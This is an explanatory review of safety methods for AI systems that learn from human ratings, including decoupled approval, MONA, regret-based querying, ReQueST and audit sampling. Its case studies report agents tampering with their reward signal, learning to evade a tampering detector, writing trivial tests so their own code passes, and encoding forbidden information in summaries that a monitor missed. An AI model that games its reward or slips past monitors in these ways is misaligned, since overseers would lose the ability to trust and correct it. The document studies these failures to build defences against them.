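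Arthur compares actions only by what Hugh would say about each one, rather than trying to collect good ratings over time. Christiano therefore expected Arthur not to try to manipulate the ratings, even if it learned to predict them from examples Hugh typed in.

Christiano also noted that Hugh might rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and that a system maximising Hugh's approval could find such actions. He suggested that Arthur should choose its internal reasoning steps by Hugh's approval too, so that it would not search for Hugh's mistakes. He thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent system this way without introducing goal-directed parts.

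Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad each mistake would be, not just which action is best. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates a collapse at −1,000 and an unnecessary detour at 0.9, driving has an expected rating of about −9, and Arthur takes the detour.

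### Replacing questions with predicted answers

In a discussion on Arbital about systems that follow orders, which the site calls genies, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far predictions could replace real questions. Christiano proposed converting any genie into a "pseudo-genie", which has only a small probability of consulting a person each time the genie would. Otherwise it predicts the person's answer and acts as if the person had given it. For example, a dinner app that makes 20 decisions a week and asks the cook about each with a probability of 1 in 20 would ask her one question a week on average.

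Christiano thought that a genie that asked every time would soon become impractical. People would have to take part in every medium- or long-term decision, and they might need help from other AI systems that also had to consult people. He argued that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would have failed too. He also made the stronger claim that, if the person behaves sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause such a failure. A system needs only a crude model of people to predict that they would not order their own deaths, and he expected its subtler errors to be regrettable but not disastrous.

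Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weaker claim, with conditions. People's answers may depend on earlier exchanges, so someone who has missed the last 99 questions might answer the next one differently. He also doubted that catastrophic errors would be obvious to the system. In his example, a person can see inside ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI reasonably predicts that the person will say "red" about the tenth, which holds white ones. The person would see an obvious mistake that the AI couldn't have detected from its data.

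Small errors can also add up. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of objecting in each round. The best guess for any round is that they won't object, so a pseudo-genie that always acts on its best guess never gets an objection. Over 100 rounds, a real person would have about a 63% chance of objecting at least once. The pseudo-genie could instead draw each answer at random according to its predicted probabilities. It would then get objections at about the right rate, but only if those probabilities were accurate.

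The disagreement was therefore mainly about how well a system could predict people in critical situations. Yudkowsky expected most genies worth building to fail at this. He also worried that a system searching for plans people would approve might find a lethal one that they would approve by mistake. Christiano thought the predictions would be good enough to avoid such disasters, though neither he nor Yudkowsky offered experimental evidence.

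Using predicted answers would remove the app's incentive to ask the cook on a busy evening only if the app predicted what she would say in calmer conditions, much as in the counterfactual remedy for riggable learning. If it learned to predict her busy-evening answers, it would reproduce them without asking.

### Judging an action the system did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to tampering, which means changing the feedback signal so that the system receives something other than what the rater gave. The paper begins with a simple but impractical safeguard, in which the system describes each action it proposes and a person scores it before the system acts. The action can't alter a score already given, but the system has to wait for someone to score every step.

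Decoupled approval avoids the wait by collecting feedback on an action drawn independently of the one the system takes:

1. In situation s, the system draws an action a from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws an action k from the same policy, independently of a, and asks the rater about k.
3. The rater gives k an approval score, δ(s, k), which takes its long-term consequences into account. Action a may have interfered with the signal, so the system receives δ(s, k) + c, where c is the corruption.
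4. The system uses the score it received to make k more or less likely in future. It makes no update for a.

In the version based on policy gradients, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, the update is

θ ← θ + α (δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is a small step size, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. Since c depends on a, and the system draws a and k independently, the average update splits into two parts:

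E[(δ + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is always zero because probabilities have to add up to 1. Making one action more likely makes others less likely, and these changes cancel when averaged over the policy. The corruption therefore doesn't affect the average update, which is the same as it would be with honest feedback.

Suppose the cook's true approval is 2 for a quiet dinner and 1 for a dinner with music, but while the music plays, every rating the app receives is 100 points too high. The table shows what the app receives if it plays the music half the time.

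| What the app asks about | Rating received while the music plays | Rating received in silence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with music | 101 | 1 | 51 |
| Quiet dinner | 102 | 2 | 52 |

In ordinary learning, the app asks only about what it has just done, so it compares 101 for the music with 2 for the quiet dinner and favours the music. In decoupled learning, it compares 51 with 52 and favours the dinner, which keeps the true difference of 1. If the app played the music 90% of the time, the averages would be 91 and 92, still a difference of 1.

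The corruption cancels on average but not in each update. With these numbers, if a policy has a single parameter for how often to play the music, its updates in the four cases are +50.5, +0.5, −51 and −1, which average −0.25. The largest update is about 200 times the size of the average, so a large bonus makes learning much slower without biasing it.

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning to estimate the approval of each action. The system asks about some actions more often than others, so it needs a correction for how often it updates each estimate. Without the correction, the method can favour tampering even with the same kind of feedback. Knowing what feedback a system receives is therefore not enough to tell what its training will encourage.

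### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where a system controls an avatar that collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple, worth 10 points, sits behind a door that opens when the avatar stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first.

The system receives feedback through pairs of blocks in the same room, and the distance between the blocks in a pair encodes the score. The avatar can push or throw the blocks, which changes the score the system reads. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the system read ever differed from the true one by more than 10. They measured task performance by the average return, where an episode's return is the total of its true rewards.

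| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
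| True rewards, which the system can't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that some tampering is accidental, since that system had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Decoupled approval with policy gradients tampered no more often than that system did.

Much of the improvement came from training on approval, even without decoupling. Both approval methods optimise only the next step, which gives the system no incentive to set up later opportunities to tamper. The systems trained on approval of their own actions tampered only when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples. Decoupling then cut the tampering rate from 26% to 12% with Q-learning and from 18% to 6% with policy gradients.

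The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering. It caught every episode of tampering by a separate system that had not trained against it. While the main system trained, the detector penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode when it put the probability of tampering above 50%. The main system eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. Testing a detector only on systems that have not trained against it can therefore overstate its reliability.

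These results come from two training runs per method, or three for standard reinforcement learning. The tampering rate for standard reinforcement learning varied by 20% between runs, and the other rates varied by less than 3%. No people took part. The approval scores came from the network trained on true rewards, which had already learned which actions lead to high reward in the long run. Training took roughly 100 million steps for most methods, far more than people could rate.

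In the Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out another limit. The simulated room resets after each episode, which undoes any tampering. Outside a simulation, the damage may last. Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing tampering, but it doesn't prevent the system from trying it once. A single attempt may do lasting damage if an assistant overwrites the program that computes its reward.

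Shah also noted that the method doesn't require raters to recognise tampering. If an assistant proposes rewriting the file that records users' satisfaction, the rater only has to notice that this doesn't help the user, and doesn't need to give the proposal an especially low score.

### Questions that sway their own answers

The proof assumes that the corruption is *query-independent*, meaning that it adds the same amount to the score whatever the system asks about. Music that raises every rating by the same amount satisfies this assumption. A glossy photograph of a curry violates it, because the photograph raises the curry's rating but not the roast's.

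Suppose the cook's true approval is 1 for the curry and 2 for the roast, but the app always asks about the curry with a photograph that raises the cook's rating by 5 points. The app receives ratings of 6 for the curry and 2 for the roast, so training favours the curry. Drawing the action and the query separately doesn't help, because the question distorts the answer.

A slightly different problem arises when taking an action raises the ratings of that same action. Uesato and colleagues call these *self-aggrandizing actions*. Suppose serving the curry makes the whole house smell of spices, which adds 5 points to any rating of curry that evening but none to ratings of the roast. If the app serves curry with probability p, curry's average rating is 1 + 5p, against 2 for the roast, so the two are equal when p is 20%. At 10%, curry averages 1.5, so training makes it rarer. At 30%, it averages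 2.5, so training makes it more common, which raises its average further.

This fits the researchers' suspicion that decoupling may still work when self-aggrandizing actions are unlikely enough at the start. They did not prove this, but they note that decoupling reduced tampering in their simulated room, which also breaks the assumption.

With language models, the query is usually the reply itself, and a confident tone raises the rating of that reply only. Decoupling could cancel the effect of an earlier message that put a user in a good mood, if the mood raised all their ratings equally, but it does not protect against a reply that makes its own mistakes hard to see. The misleading arguments and programs in Wen and colleagues' experiments were of this kind.

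### Raters who have to look ahead

A system that optimises only the next step depends on the rater to judge what will happen later. If the cook rates tonight's plan without considering that it uses up the food for Thursday, the app has no other way to learn that this matters. In Christiano's chess example, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

Decoupling makes the rater's task harder, because the system may never carry out the action it asks about, and the rater then has to imagine the consequences. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger units of behaviour, since a person can judge "move to the door" more easily than a series of motor commands. But a larger unit also gives the system more opportunity to tamper within a single action.

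*Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) accepts this dependence on the rater as the price of safety. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aimed it at *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward for unwanted behaviour through several steps that would not achieve this separately. An ordinary system chooses each action to maximise the reward for that action plus all later rewards. A MONA system chooses the action a that maximises

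r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the rater's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Later rewards never flow back to earlier actions, so the system gains nothing by preparing a trick for a future step. The rater doesn't have to detect the trick for this to work.

For example, the dinner app's incentive to question the cook on a busy evening depends on next week's score, which MONA doesn't count when rewarding the decision to ask. If the cook thinks a busy evening is no better a time to ask than any other, the app gains nothing by choosing one, even if she is unaware of the incentive.

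Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA system has an incentive to influence its current situation and current reward, but not later ones. They state that this leaves an incentive to manipulate the rater's approval of the current action, for instance by making the action look more useful than it is. MONA therefore removes the incentive to ask a question now to benefit from it later, but the system can still benefit from winning approval with a question that flatters the rater. MONA also does not guarantee that a system will not find a multi-step trick by chance, or carry one over from earlier training.

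### Tests of MONA with language models

Two of the three experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the test cases for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model was therefore helping to choose the questions used to judge its own work. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

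After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Training with MONA used the same scores for each step but did not pass the program's score back to the test-writing step. The MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The result held across ten training runs per method.

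In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan after reading only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Rewarded decisions scored +1 and all others scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

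The ordinary model scored higher than this. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants, whom the data favoured, than for English ones, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality in its summaries. When the researchers swapped the nationality in an application and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score.

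The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In another version of the loan test, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval score. The model in training learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the hints influenced the frozen copy's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the rater, not on the results of carrying it out. A developer who shows raters the outcomes to make them more accurate may therefore bring the incentive back.

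### The cost in performance

Both MONA models earned lower measured rewards than the ordinary ones, but these losses were harmless because the ordinary models got their extra reward from trivial tests in one case and forbidden information in the other. MONA loses useful performance when a strategy is good but no rater would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Leading players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it, because the raters would have marked it down. Neither experiment contained a strategy like this, so they do not measure how much useful performance MONA loses.

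The theory puts some limits on the loss in performance. If the approval scores reflect how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert. If the scores reflect ideal foresight, it does as well as any system could. Real raters fall short of both conditions in ways that are hard to predict.

The third test, a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, shows the trade-off more directly. The system should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with a box and then push in both boxes for extra reward. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the system optimised (its horizon) and how much random error the approval scores contained. A longer horizon helped the system complete the task when the approval scores were poor, but also made it more likely to block the camera. With moderate error, they could find a horizon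 long enough for the task but too short for blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. Outside an experiment, a developer would not know how many steps that strategy takes.

One version of the experiment also started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't just keep the system from discovering the trick.

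All of these approval scores in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced them with scores learned from examples. One classifier predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to the trick, and the approval score was the difference between their predictions.

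| Source of approval or reward | Used the camera trick | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward (original study's data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Ideal approval (original study's data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Best learned approval (new run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The system with learned approval never used the trick, but it rarely completed the task either. The new run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had a single run. As Heath points out, a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Longer training could produce a capable system that still avoids the trick, or one that learns it.

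Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Raters would also find it hardest to predict which actions will turn out well in those cases. The researchers do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring and correcting unwanted behaviour usually works well enough.

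## Restricting which questions may be asked

Some safeguards restrict which questions a system may ask, or what it may do until someone answers, whereas decoupled approval and MONA only change how training uses feedback. Under these restrictions, a dinner app might have to ask first about the mistakes that could do the most harm, leave nuts out of every meal until the cook permits them, or let a separate program choose some of its questions. Most of the evidence comes from proofs and tests with simulated users, though one larger experiment used data from paid contractors.

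### Planning for the worst case

Information gain ranked the nut allergy low because the allergy was unlikely. *Minimax regret* ignores probabilities and considers only how much the system could lose. A plan's *regret* under a particular reward function is how much less reward it earns than the best plan. Suppose the app has to choose between a curry and a roast without knowing whether the cook loves or dislikes spicy food.

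| Plan | Reward if she loves hot food | Reward if she dislikes it | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Roast | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The *maximin* rule, which maximises the lowest reward, picks the roast because it never scores less than 4. But a cook who loves hot food would get 6 points less from the roast than from the curry, while a cook who dislikes hot food would get only 1 point less from the curry than from the roast. Minimax regret therefore picks the curry.

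The idea also works for systems that act over many steps and know only a range for each reward. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it in three stages:

- R(π, r) = max V(π′, r) − V(π, r) is the regret of policy π under reward function r. V is the expected total reward, and the maximum runs over all policies π′.
- MR(π) = max R(π, r) is the policy's largest regret under any reward function that fits what the system knows.
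- MMR = min MR(π) is the smallest value of MR that any policy achieves.

If the chosen policy has a largest regret of 3, no other policy can beat its expected reward by more than 3 points, whichever remaining reward function is the true one.

The same measure can rank questions. In the earlier example, the app chooses between a satay, worth 9 points without a nut allergy and −200 with one, and a roast worth 6 either way. The satay's largest regret is 206 and the roast's is 3, so the app plans the roast. Asking about the allergy would cut the largest regret from 3 to 0, while asking whether the cook loves hot food would cut it only from 1 to 0, so the allergy question comes first. The ranking would be the same if the chance of an allergy were one in a million. This protects the household but could waste questions on remote possibilities.

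Regan and Boutilier studied questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the reward's range of possible values, so either answer halves the range. They compared two rules for deciding which reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest range. The other multiplies the width of each range by how often the current best policy, or the policy that exposes its largest regret, would collect that reward, and picks the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy collects does not affect the regret.

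The tests used 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, and a program answered the questions. The rule based on regret found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average and proved a policy optimal after fewer than 100. By the end, its ranges for the rewards had 68% of their original total width, compared with 16% under the widest-range rule. The system had learned less about the rewards overall but more about the ones that affected its decisions. In a larger test, where the system allocated computing resources between servers, it asked about 12% of the 900 combinations of situation and action.

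These results depend on correct answers. A wrong answer removes the true value from the range, and later questions cover only the half that remains. If one answer in 100 is wrong, a run of 50 answers contains at least one error about 40% of the time. Regan and Boutilier left mistaken answers to future work. Their exact calculation is practical only for small problems, and the faster approximation can underestimate the largest regret, so a system that relied on it might stop asking too early.

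A system can also plan for the worst case while it is still asking questions. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a robot in a simulated grid samples the reward functions it still considers possible. It values each square by the lowest reward that any sampled function gives it, or by the average reward minus a penalty for variance. Liampas reports that the method was more efficient and accurate than earlier ones. But a sample can miss a rare danger. If the dinner app drew 20 hypotheses about a household with a 1% chance of an allergy, the sample would have an 82% chance of not including the allergy.

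### Asking permission for side effects

Minimax regret still allows a system to act on a guess, as the app does when it serves curry to a cook who may dislike hot food. A stricter rule forbids certain actions until a person has approved them. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) develops such a rule for side effects, the changes a system makes on the way to its goal. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a building. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some of those also involve moving boxes that may hold fragile objects. The user has not said which of these changes are acceptable.

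The robot sorts the features of the building into free, locked and unknown, and treats unknown features as locked until the user permits a change, so it never dirties the carpet without permission. This guarantee holds only if the robot's model of the building is right, the user's answers are accurate, and the list of features includes everything the user cares about.

Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious, so the robot considers only the features that its best plan would alter under some set of answers. In the example, these are the carpet, one door and two boxes. No best plan involves the third box or the outer door, whatever the user says about the other features. If the robot may interrupt the user only once, with a question about at most k features, it picks the set with the smallest maximum regret, measured against the other sets it could have asked about.

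A badly chosen question makes the robot less efficient but not less safe, because its final plan can change only features that the user has permitted. Developers can therefore use rough approximations to choose the question without weakening this safety guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It found the same questions as an exhaustive search, in much less time. A simpler greedy rule, which at each step added all the unknown features that one plan would change, did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few features. The exact method's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. Every trial had a carpet-free route, so the robot always had a safe plan and asked only to find a better one.

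Often a system starts without a plan that it knows is safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses how to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions. In a kitchen version of one of its examples, an app can make two dishes that both need the oven. One would also use up the last eggs, and the other the last cheese. The chance that the cook will permit the oven is 0.5, and the chance for each ingredient is 0.6. An app that starts with the permission it is most likely to get asks about an ingredient first and needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the oven, it needs only 1.7, because a single "no" rules out both dishes.

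The best order depends on the probabilities. If the cook will almost certainly allow the oven (0.9) but probably won't give up either ingredient (0.1 each), the app should start with the ingredients, because two refusals would rule out both dishes. This takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 if the app starts with the oven.

Zhang and colleagues order the questions in larger problems by scoring how much progress each answer is likely to make towards finding a safe plan and towards proving that there isn't one. In simulated buildings with 10 to 14 carpets, their two scoring rules needed almost as few questions as the best possible order. Computing the best order for 14 carpets took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than using either rule. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the robot knew how likely each permission was, and that one answer revealed nothing about the others.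 Real answers are often related, since a user who lets the robot move one box will probably let it move a similar one.

Permission can also be broader than the user intended. A user who lets the robot open a door may assume it will close the door afterwards so the cat can't escape. The 2018 paper suggests treating "may change" and "may change if it changes back" as separate permissions. Closing the door takes one extra step, so the robot can then ask only whether it may open the door briefly.

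Under this approach, a "yes" gives the system more plans to choose from, which can raise its best score but never lower it. The simulated robots could not exploit this because each user's answers were fixed before the first question. But a system that learned which wording gets permission could have an incentive to use it. The approach therefore needs a second safeguard, such as neutral wording that the developers have tested on people.

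### Asking about imagined behaviour

People cannot give informed permission for something they have never considered. Ordinary training from human feedback has a related problem, because raters judge what the system has actually done. To learn that raters dislike driving off a cliff, the system first has to drive off one. *ReQueST*, short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation, avoids this by asking people about simulated behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe the method in four steps:

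1. The software trains a *generative model* on recordings of earlier behaviour. The model predicts where the system might start and what each action would lead to.
2. It uses this model to invent sequences of behaviour, called trajectories, to show to the user.
3. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the software refits an ensemble of reward models to the labels.
4. The software repeats the second and third steps until the user is satisfied with the reward model's predictions. Only then does the system act in the real environment, by planning ahead with both models.

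In each round, the software generates four trajectories. One maximises disagreement within the ensemble, one is as unlike the earlier examples as possible, one has the highest predicted reward, and one has the lowest. The high-reward trajectory can reveal errors that every model in the ensemble shares, which selection based on uncertainty never targets. If all the models wrongly predict a very high reward for some behaviour, the search for high rewards is likely to find it and show it to the user. The low-reward trajectory supplies examples of danger, which ordinary recordings seldom contain.

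To find each trajectory τ, the software maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is one of the four scores and p(τ) is the probability that the generative model gives the trajectory. The constant λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. With a low λ, the software can show the user situations that recordings rarely contain, but the result may be incomprehensible. With a high λ, it shows more plausible behaviour and may miss unusual dangers.

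Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks with simulated users: recognising handwritten digits, moving to a goal on a flat map and driving a car in a video game. On the map, the system trained in the corner opposite a trap, then started next to it in testing. Methods that asked about real behaviour learned nothing about the trap, because the system rarely went near it in training. The systems they produced never reached the goal, and 75% of their attempts ended in the trap. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe position without the system visiting any, and its system always avoided the trap but did not always reach the goal. A chart in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) shows its success rate fluctuating between about 60% and 80%.

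The map test favoured ReQueST. The researchers coded the rules of movement by hand, so the method had no generative model to learn. They also let it propose a jump from the starting point to anywhere on the map, including into the trap. In the digit task, the reward model was trained on the digits 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4, but the generative model had been trained on all ten. When the starting conditions in testing matched those in training, ReQueST did no better on either task than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

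The car game was a harder test because the software had to learn how the game's images change as the car moves. Unrestricted searches produced sequences that made no sense, so the researchers started each one from a real image and limited it to what was possible under the model. ReQueST still beat the methods that used real behaviour. The researchers also tried removing each of the four kinds of trajectory in turn. Removing the low-reward ones hurt performance most, because it left the reward model with few examples of the car leaving the road.

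Collecting the recordings can be dangerous. In these tests, they came mostly from random actions, which may lead to unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues note that developers can reuse one generative model for many later tasks, and can train it on safe demonstrations instead.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the second option with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Twenty people spent eight hours each exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying to avoid its dangers, and the software learned from their recordings to generate video of the arena. One contractor per round then watched 700 generated clips in all, over ten hours, and drew a curve for each showing how good the behaviour was from moment to moment. The system had to collect three apples. In one version of the arena it could fall off the edge, and in another it could disturb the blocks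 that carried its reward signal, as in the Unlock Door experiment.

| Method in the cliff-edge arena | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | About 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning; all falls during training were the contractors' own |
| Standard reinforcement learning with true rewards | 3 | More than 900 falls before it learned to avoid the edge, even in the best case |
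| Random actions | About 1 | Fell in about half of the test episodes |

Leaving the recordings that contained the contractors' falls out of training made no significant difference to the system's safety in testing. In the arena with the blocks, only ReQueST could do the task, while an agent trained with standard reinforcement learning pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward fixed at a high value.

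This is much stronger evidence than the map test, since real people supplied the recordings and the judgements. But the contractors had instructions on how to score each clip, so the experiment did not test whether ReQueST can learn preferences that nobody has written down. The researchers also hard-coded a bonus for eating an apple, because the curves rewarded being near one and the system would otherwise have stood beside the apple instead of eating it.

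The method depends on people recognising danger, or the approach to it, in a generated video. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe grip differs only slightly from one that drops the cup. They also warn that a future system might tamper with its feedback in ways that people can't recognise. Searching for high predicted rewards could make this worse, because it may find behaviour that looks excellent to the rater but isn't. The reward model would then learn from the rater's mistaken approval.

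### Asking for help before an irreversible step

ReQueST tries to settle what is dangerous before the system acts. A system that meets new situations after its release needs some way to stop and ask, and theorists have worked out when a limited number of questions can be enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a system that chooses an action in each round and can ask a *mentor*, a person or program that acts well, what to do. The payoff μₜ in round t is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe. Over T rounds, the chance of avoiding one altogether is the product

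μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small daily risks become serious over time because the probabilities of staying safe each day multiply. A system that is 99.9% safe each day has a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 days. Under ordinary learning theory, the total loss can keep growing as long as the average loss per round shrinks. By that standard, 100 bad dinners in 10,000 might be good progress, but that standard is too weak if each bad dinner could kill someone. In that case, the total excess risk compared with the mentor has to shrink towards zero.

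Their first result is that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, if each household's rule about what is safe to eat is unrelated to the others, an answer about one household doesn't help the app with the next, so the app has to ask again or guess.

The second result is positive but requires the mentor's behaviour to be learnable, meaning that a system could learn to predict it in a setting where mistakes are harmless. For such mentors, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose excess risk and rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The total number of questions can still rise, for example from 100 in 10,000 rounds to 1,000 in a million.

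*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the main idea. The system acts alone when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. A dinner app could plan alone for a household like those it has asked about, but ask before a new guest's first meal. The safety of this approach depends on how the system measures closeness. If the app compared guests by age and favourite dishes but not allergies, it could treat a guest with a nut allergy as familiar and plan the meal without asking.

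The guarantee is also only that the system avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would, so a mentor who accepts a 10% chance of disaster leaves the system with at least about that much risk. The proof allows an adversary to choose the mentor's policy, but only before the first round, so it does not cover a mentor who gets tired or starts agreeing with whatever the system suggests. The system could not detect that the answers had got worse, because it never observes the payoffs and learns only from those answers.

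These mathematical results do not show how many questions a real assistant would need to ask before it became safe. That number would depend on how varied its situations are and on whether the mentor replies before the assistant has to act.

### Tired raters and automatic approval

A system that asks for permission too often can make people stop reading the requests. Suppose the dinner app asks the cook to approve each purchase, and she reads ten requests a week carefully and approves the rest without looking. If the app sends ten requests in a week and one is for peanut oil, she will catch it. If it sends 50 in random order, she will catch it only 20% of the time, so the extra requests make the household less safe.

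Automatic approval would also undermine the permission rule of Zhang and colleagues, since their robot treats every "yes" as correct. If a user mistakenly permits 5% of the changes they care about, and the robot asks about ten of these, there is a 40% chance of at least one wrong permission. Answering many questions can also be tiring. In the experiments with contractors, Rahtz and colleagues described the task as extremely monotonous, and in one round, delays in the interface gave contractors mild motion sickness. They recommend good pay, free breaks and more people working shorter sessions, but they did not measure how much accuracy the contractors lost as they got tired.

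The effort of refusing can also affect what people approve. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues on greenhouse gas figures, people accepted more wrong values when they had to type a correction to reject one. An approval screen should therefore make refusing as easy as approving, and a refusal should not restart the task or bring back the same request in different words.

A penalty for each question, like the one Bıyık and colleagues subtract from information gain, reduces the number of questions but doesn't guarantee that the important ones get asked. A weekly cap has the same problem. If the app may send only ten requests, it should rank possible requests by the harm a mistake could do and treat everything it did not ask about as forbidden. If silence counted as consent, a system could get risky actions through by using its ten requests on harmless ones.

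Developers can estimate how often a person approves requests automatically by planting some that a careful person would refuse, and blocking the action whatever the answer. If the person approves 8 of 20 planted requests, the estimated rate is 40%, though with so few tests the true rate could easily be 20% or 60%. The planted requests have to resemble realistic mistakes, because obvious ones test only whether people are paying attention. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study nearly always caught answers to the wrong prompt, but a confident tone still swayed them.

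### Questions the system did not choose

Even a careful rater can give misleading answers if the system controls every question. One remedy is an *audit sample*, a set of queries drawn at random by a separate program. That program also phrases the queries using a tested template and sends them at times the system doesn't control. Developers who already collect such a sample to measure the reward model fairly can also check for steering by comparing its answers with the answers to the system's own queries.

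Suppose 60% of households tell the dinner app that they prefer curry when asked questions it chose and worded itself, but an audit of 100 households finds that 50% do. With 100 households, a gap of 10 points could occur by chance about one time in 20, but with 400 it would be very unlikely. An auditor could not tell from the gap whether the app had learned to steer people or had just asked badly, but either would be a reason to stop trusting its questions.

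An audit of average answers can miss harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues trained a model that encouraged harmful habits in 2% of its simulated users, a group that would make up only about 8 people in a sample of 400. Auditors could include more people from at-risk groups if they knew which groups those were. A random sample also cannot reveal that the system has already changed a preference, because people would give the same answer to both kinds of question. Detecting such a change requires answers from before people used the system, or from similar people who never did.

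Developers can go further and have a separate process choose all the queries. In decoupled approval, the query is already about an action drawn independently of the one the system takes, but both actions come from the same policy. A process with no reward of its own would have no incentive to pick convenient questions. It has to control the timing, the wording and the choice of person as well as the subject, because the system could otherwise rig the result, as the child does by choosing which parent to ask. Training this process on the system's results would bring the incentive back, so developers must avoid that too. In the loan experiment with MONA, approval scores that depended on outcomes removed the protection in much the same way.

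Randomly selected questions are often less informative than those chosen by the selection rule. A mixed scheme might let the rule choose nine questions in ten and choose the rest at random for the audit. The audit would take about a tenth of the rater's time, but collecting enough answers from one household would take months, so the scheme works better for systems with many users.

Logs make steering easier to detect afterward. For each query, a useful log records the exact wording, the options and their order, the time, who answered, what the system predicted and how its estimate changed. Cursor says it used monitoring to catch Composer's shift away from editing code, but a change in how often a model edits code is easier to see than a change in how it words its questions.

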